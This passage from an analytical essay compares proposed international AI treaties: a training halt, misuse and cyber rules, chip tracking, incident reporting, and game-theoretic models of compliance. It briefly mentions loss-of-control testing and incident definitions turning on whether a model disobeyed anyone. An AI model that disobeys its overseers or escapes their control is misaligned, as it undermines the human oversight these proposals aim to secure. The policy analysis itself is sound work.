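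|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, by Scher and colleagues | Training and research | Nearly all states, led by the US and China | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence | Perhaps decades | Gives up its lead |
| Outline by Amodei | Training, internal use and release | US frontier companies first | Tests, audits, evaluators inside companies | Permanent, with a wait for each stronger model | Slows down but keeps export controls |
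| Biological misuse | Access to models, sale of DNA | Nearly all states | Test purchases | Permanent | Very small cost |
| Cyber attack | Use against vital services, access, reports of flaws | Cyber powers and AI suppliers | Traces of attacks, developers' records | Permanent for attacks, temporary for some access limits | Loses some options for spying and attack |
| Dominance | Size of the lead, access to models | Leaders and their rivals | Chip counts, audits, declared internal models | While anyone could pull far ahead | Gives up part of its lead |
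| Military competition | Use of weapons, crisis calls | Main military powers | Strike records, visible weapon features | Permanent, with reviews | Loses some speed and surprise |
| Handover of decisions | Final say in public decisions, published figures | Competing economies | Court records, company accounts | While competition pushes states to delegate | Small cost |
| Shared benefits | Distribution of money and computing | Leaders and recipients | Accounts and usage records | While the gap in wealth lasts | Pays, perhaps in return for restraint |
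| Human rights | Use by police and officials | Any state, ideally all | Searches compared with court orders | Permanent | Limits its own agencies |
| Safety standards | Sale and use of products | States that trade in them | Product tests, audits of regulators | Permanent, with frequent revision | Accepts audits and gains easier trade |

Only the halt, the American outline and the rules against dominance limit how developers train AI. The other rules mostly apply after somebody has built a model. A ban on new training would not stop a hacker from using a model from 2026, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models that are already public. A halt meant to prevent misuse would therefore block future models that would do mostly good and leave today's dangerous ones in use.

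The number of countries that need to join differs almost as much. Requiring gene suppliers to screen orders works only if nearly every country does it, but two military powers can agree to answer each other's crisis calls without involving any other country. A rule against mass surveillance protects people in every state that follows it, however many others stay out.

How each measure would affect the leading state explains much of the politics. The United States would lose its lead under a halt and some of it under a balance-of-power guarantee, but it would give up almost nothing under a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

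### Where the rules overlap

Chip tracking would help with several of these problems. Pessimists need it to find forbidden training runs. A state that fears dominance needs it to judge how far ahead its rival is, and a donor needs it to confirm that the chips it gave to a regional data centre are still there. But these purposes require different levels of detail. A rough count of large data centres might be enough to reassure the state that fears dominance, while enforcing a halt requires finding clusters as small as 17 chips.

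Protecting models from theft is nearly as useful. A thief can remove a model's safeguards whether he wants to make a virus or build a stronger model. But theft is also one way for lagging countries to catch up, so good security preserves the leader's advantage. Lagging countries would have more reason to support security rules if they had some lawful access to the models.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act already requires frontier developers to report incidents, but that the scope of this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software library service, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. A treaty would need a clearer definition, preferably one that covers near misses and doesn't depend on whether the model disobeyed anyone.

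Testing also serves several purposes. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If AI is easy to align, the tests for loss of control will find little, but the other three remain worthwhile. Anthropic (2026) combines such tests with outside evaluators and public incident reports, and asks governments to fund better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

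### Where the rules conflict

Rules against misuse keep powerful models away from most people, while fairness and the balance of power are reasons to share them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize" (Fortune, 2026). Vetting users can settle part of this dispute, since approved hospitals in Nairobi and Lyon could both use a model that neither can download. But vetting doesn't help when a rival government wants its own copy.

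A single international project would reduce the race between its members, but it would also put the most capable models under one management. Scher and colleagues fear that on the present course perhaps one to ten people will control superintelligence, and a joint project could leave the number just as small. Its members could require several governments to approve each major use, but then any one of these governments might block a vaccine programme to win a concession elsewhere. If each government kept a copy of the models instead, no director could monopolise them, but they would be easier to steal.

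The draft's permission to bomb data centres conflicts with crisis stability. A pessimist can defend it as a last resort against extinction. But if AI is obedient, the clause gives a frightened government a legal justification for striking first, and the country it attacks may not believe that chips are the only target. The rules on researchers also raise a human rights problem, because governments would monitor where people work based on what they know.

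The biggest conflict is over the benefits that a halt gives up, which an optimist regards as almost certain. Suppose misuse and war have a 6 per cent chance of causing 200 units of harm over ten years, an expected harm of 12. A halt that prevented all of it but gave up 10 units of benefit would be 2 units better than no rules. Narrow rules that halved the expected harm and gave up 1 unit of benefit would be 5 units better than no rules. Once states had those rules, a halt could prevent at most another 6 units of expected harm and would still give up 10 units of benefit.

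So an optimist could think a halt is better than nothing and still have good reason to reject it. A pessimist might add a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000, that adds 1,000 to the expected loss without a halt, which makes the halt clearly the better choice.

### Checks that serve several purposes

Aarne and Petrie sort the possible uses of their specially built chips into preventing malicious use, enforcing safety norms, limiting military AI and keeping relations between states stable. Only enforcing safety norms is mainly about loss of control. Rival states would all have to trust the chips. One solution is for each of two blocs to supply its own guard processor, with the device locking whenever the two processors disagree. The extra hardware might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

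They would also have testers take apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and over 99.9 per cent for 10,000. Training a large model in secret takes thousands of chips, so testers would probably catch anyone who tried. A thief copying a finished model may need only one altered device, which testers would have a one in a thousand chance of finding. The check is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on training than at preventing theft.

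With the methods of 2025, training a model also needs much faster connections between a data centre's chips than running a finished one does. Slow cables could therefore prevent training while letting people use existing AI. They would not stop a plotter, who only wants to use a model. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with models.

Evaluators inside companies have the widest range of uses, since they can test for dangerous skills, ask about undeclared models and look for secret loyalties. Other checks have one main purpose. Test orders to gene suppliers help guard against dangerous viruses, while comparing searches with court orders helps monitor police surveillance. The list of approved training techniques and the interviews with former AI researchers would serve the halt and little else, so an optimist would have almost no reason to pay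 for them.

### How much temptation a treaty can survive

A check has to catch cheating early enough to make it unattractive. The model of a renewed race by Aarne and Petrie can help to show how early. In simplified form, it has four parameters:

- *V* is the value of keeping the agreement
- *W* is the value of winning the race
- *p* is the cheater's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens
- *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe

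If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a state keeps the agreement when:

*p* × *W* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *V*

Suppose a government thinks AI is easy to align and puts the chance of catastrophe from misuse or war at 2 per cent. With *W* at 1.5, as in the original model, it will keep an agreement worth 1 as long as a cheater's chance of winning is at most about 68 per cent. A halt is worth less to this government because it would lose the benefits of AI. If the halt is worth 0.7, the government will comply only when a cheater's chance of winning is at most about 48 per cent.

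A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent would keep the same halt even if a cheater had a 93 per cent chance of winning. Optimists would therefore need much better checks to make a halt last, although they have less reason to want one.

Building the rules into the chips could help. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that do this from agreements that rely on verification. If the chips block forbidden work, a cheater has to replace them or break their protection before the race can start, which gives others time to respond. The model is crude because it treats every race as either won or lost. A state with a small lead might gain something from cheating without winning outright, which would make agreements harder to keep than these figures suggest.

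### Whether many reasons add up to one strong treaty

Having many reasons for binding rules does not by itself justify a very strong treaty. Suppose there are eight independent reasons, each with a 40 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 per cent, which is a strong argument for having some binding rule. However, a provision that depends on only one of those reasons still has a 40 per cent chance of being justified.

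The case for a provision is stronger when several reasons support it. If three of the eight support chip tracking, the chance that at least one of them is sound is about 78 per cent, assuming they are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because most of these reasons depend on AI becoming very capable and so could fail together. Other reasons may give a provision no support or count against it. Fear of dominance is some reason to cap training, but human rights are not, and the wish to share AI's benefits is a reason to let training continue.

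States could still combine unrelated provisions in one treaty, as when poorer countries accept limits in return for access. But a larger treaty gives each government more to object to. The United States stayed out of the whole Law of the Sea convention largely because of its rules on seabed mining. Scher and colleagues expect several agreements to cover the different parts of their draft, much as separate treaties deal with nuclear inspections, nonproliferation and the size of arsenals.

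They also sketch how states might reach a halt in stages. First, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyber attacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. An optimist could support that promise, and then chip tracking, without agreeing to the ban on training. But each step would make a later ban easier to impose. Someone unsure whether AI will be easy to align may welcome that. Someone who mainly fears an oppressive regulator has reason to insist that any ban require a new treaty.
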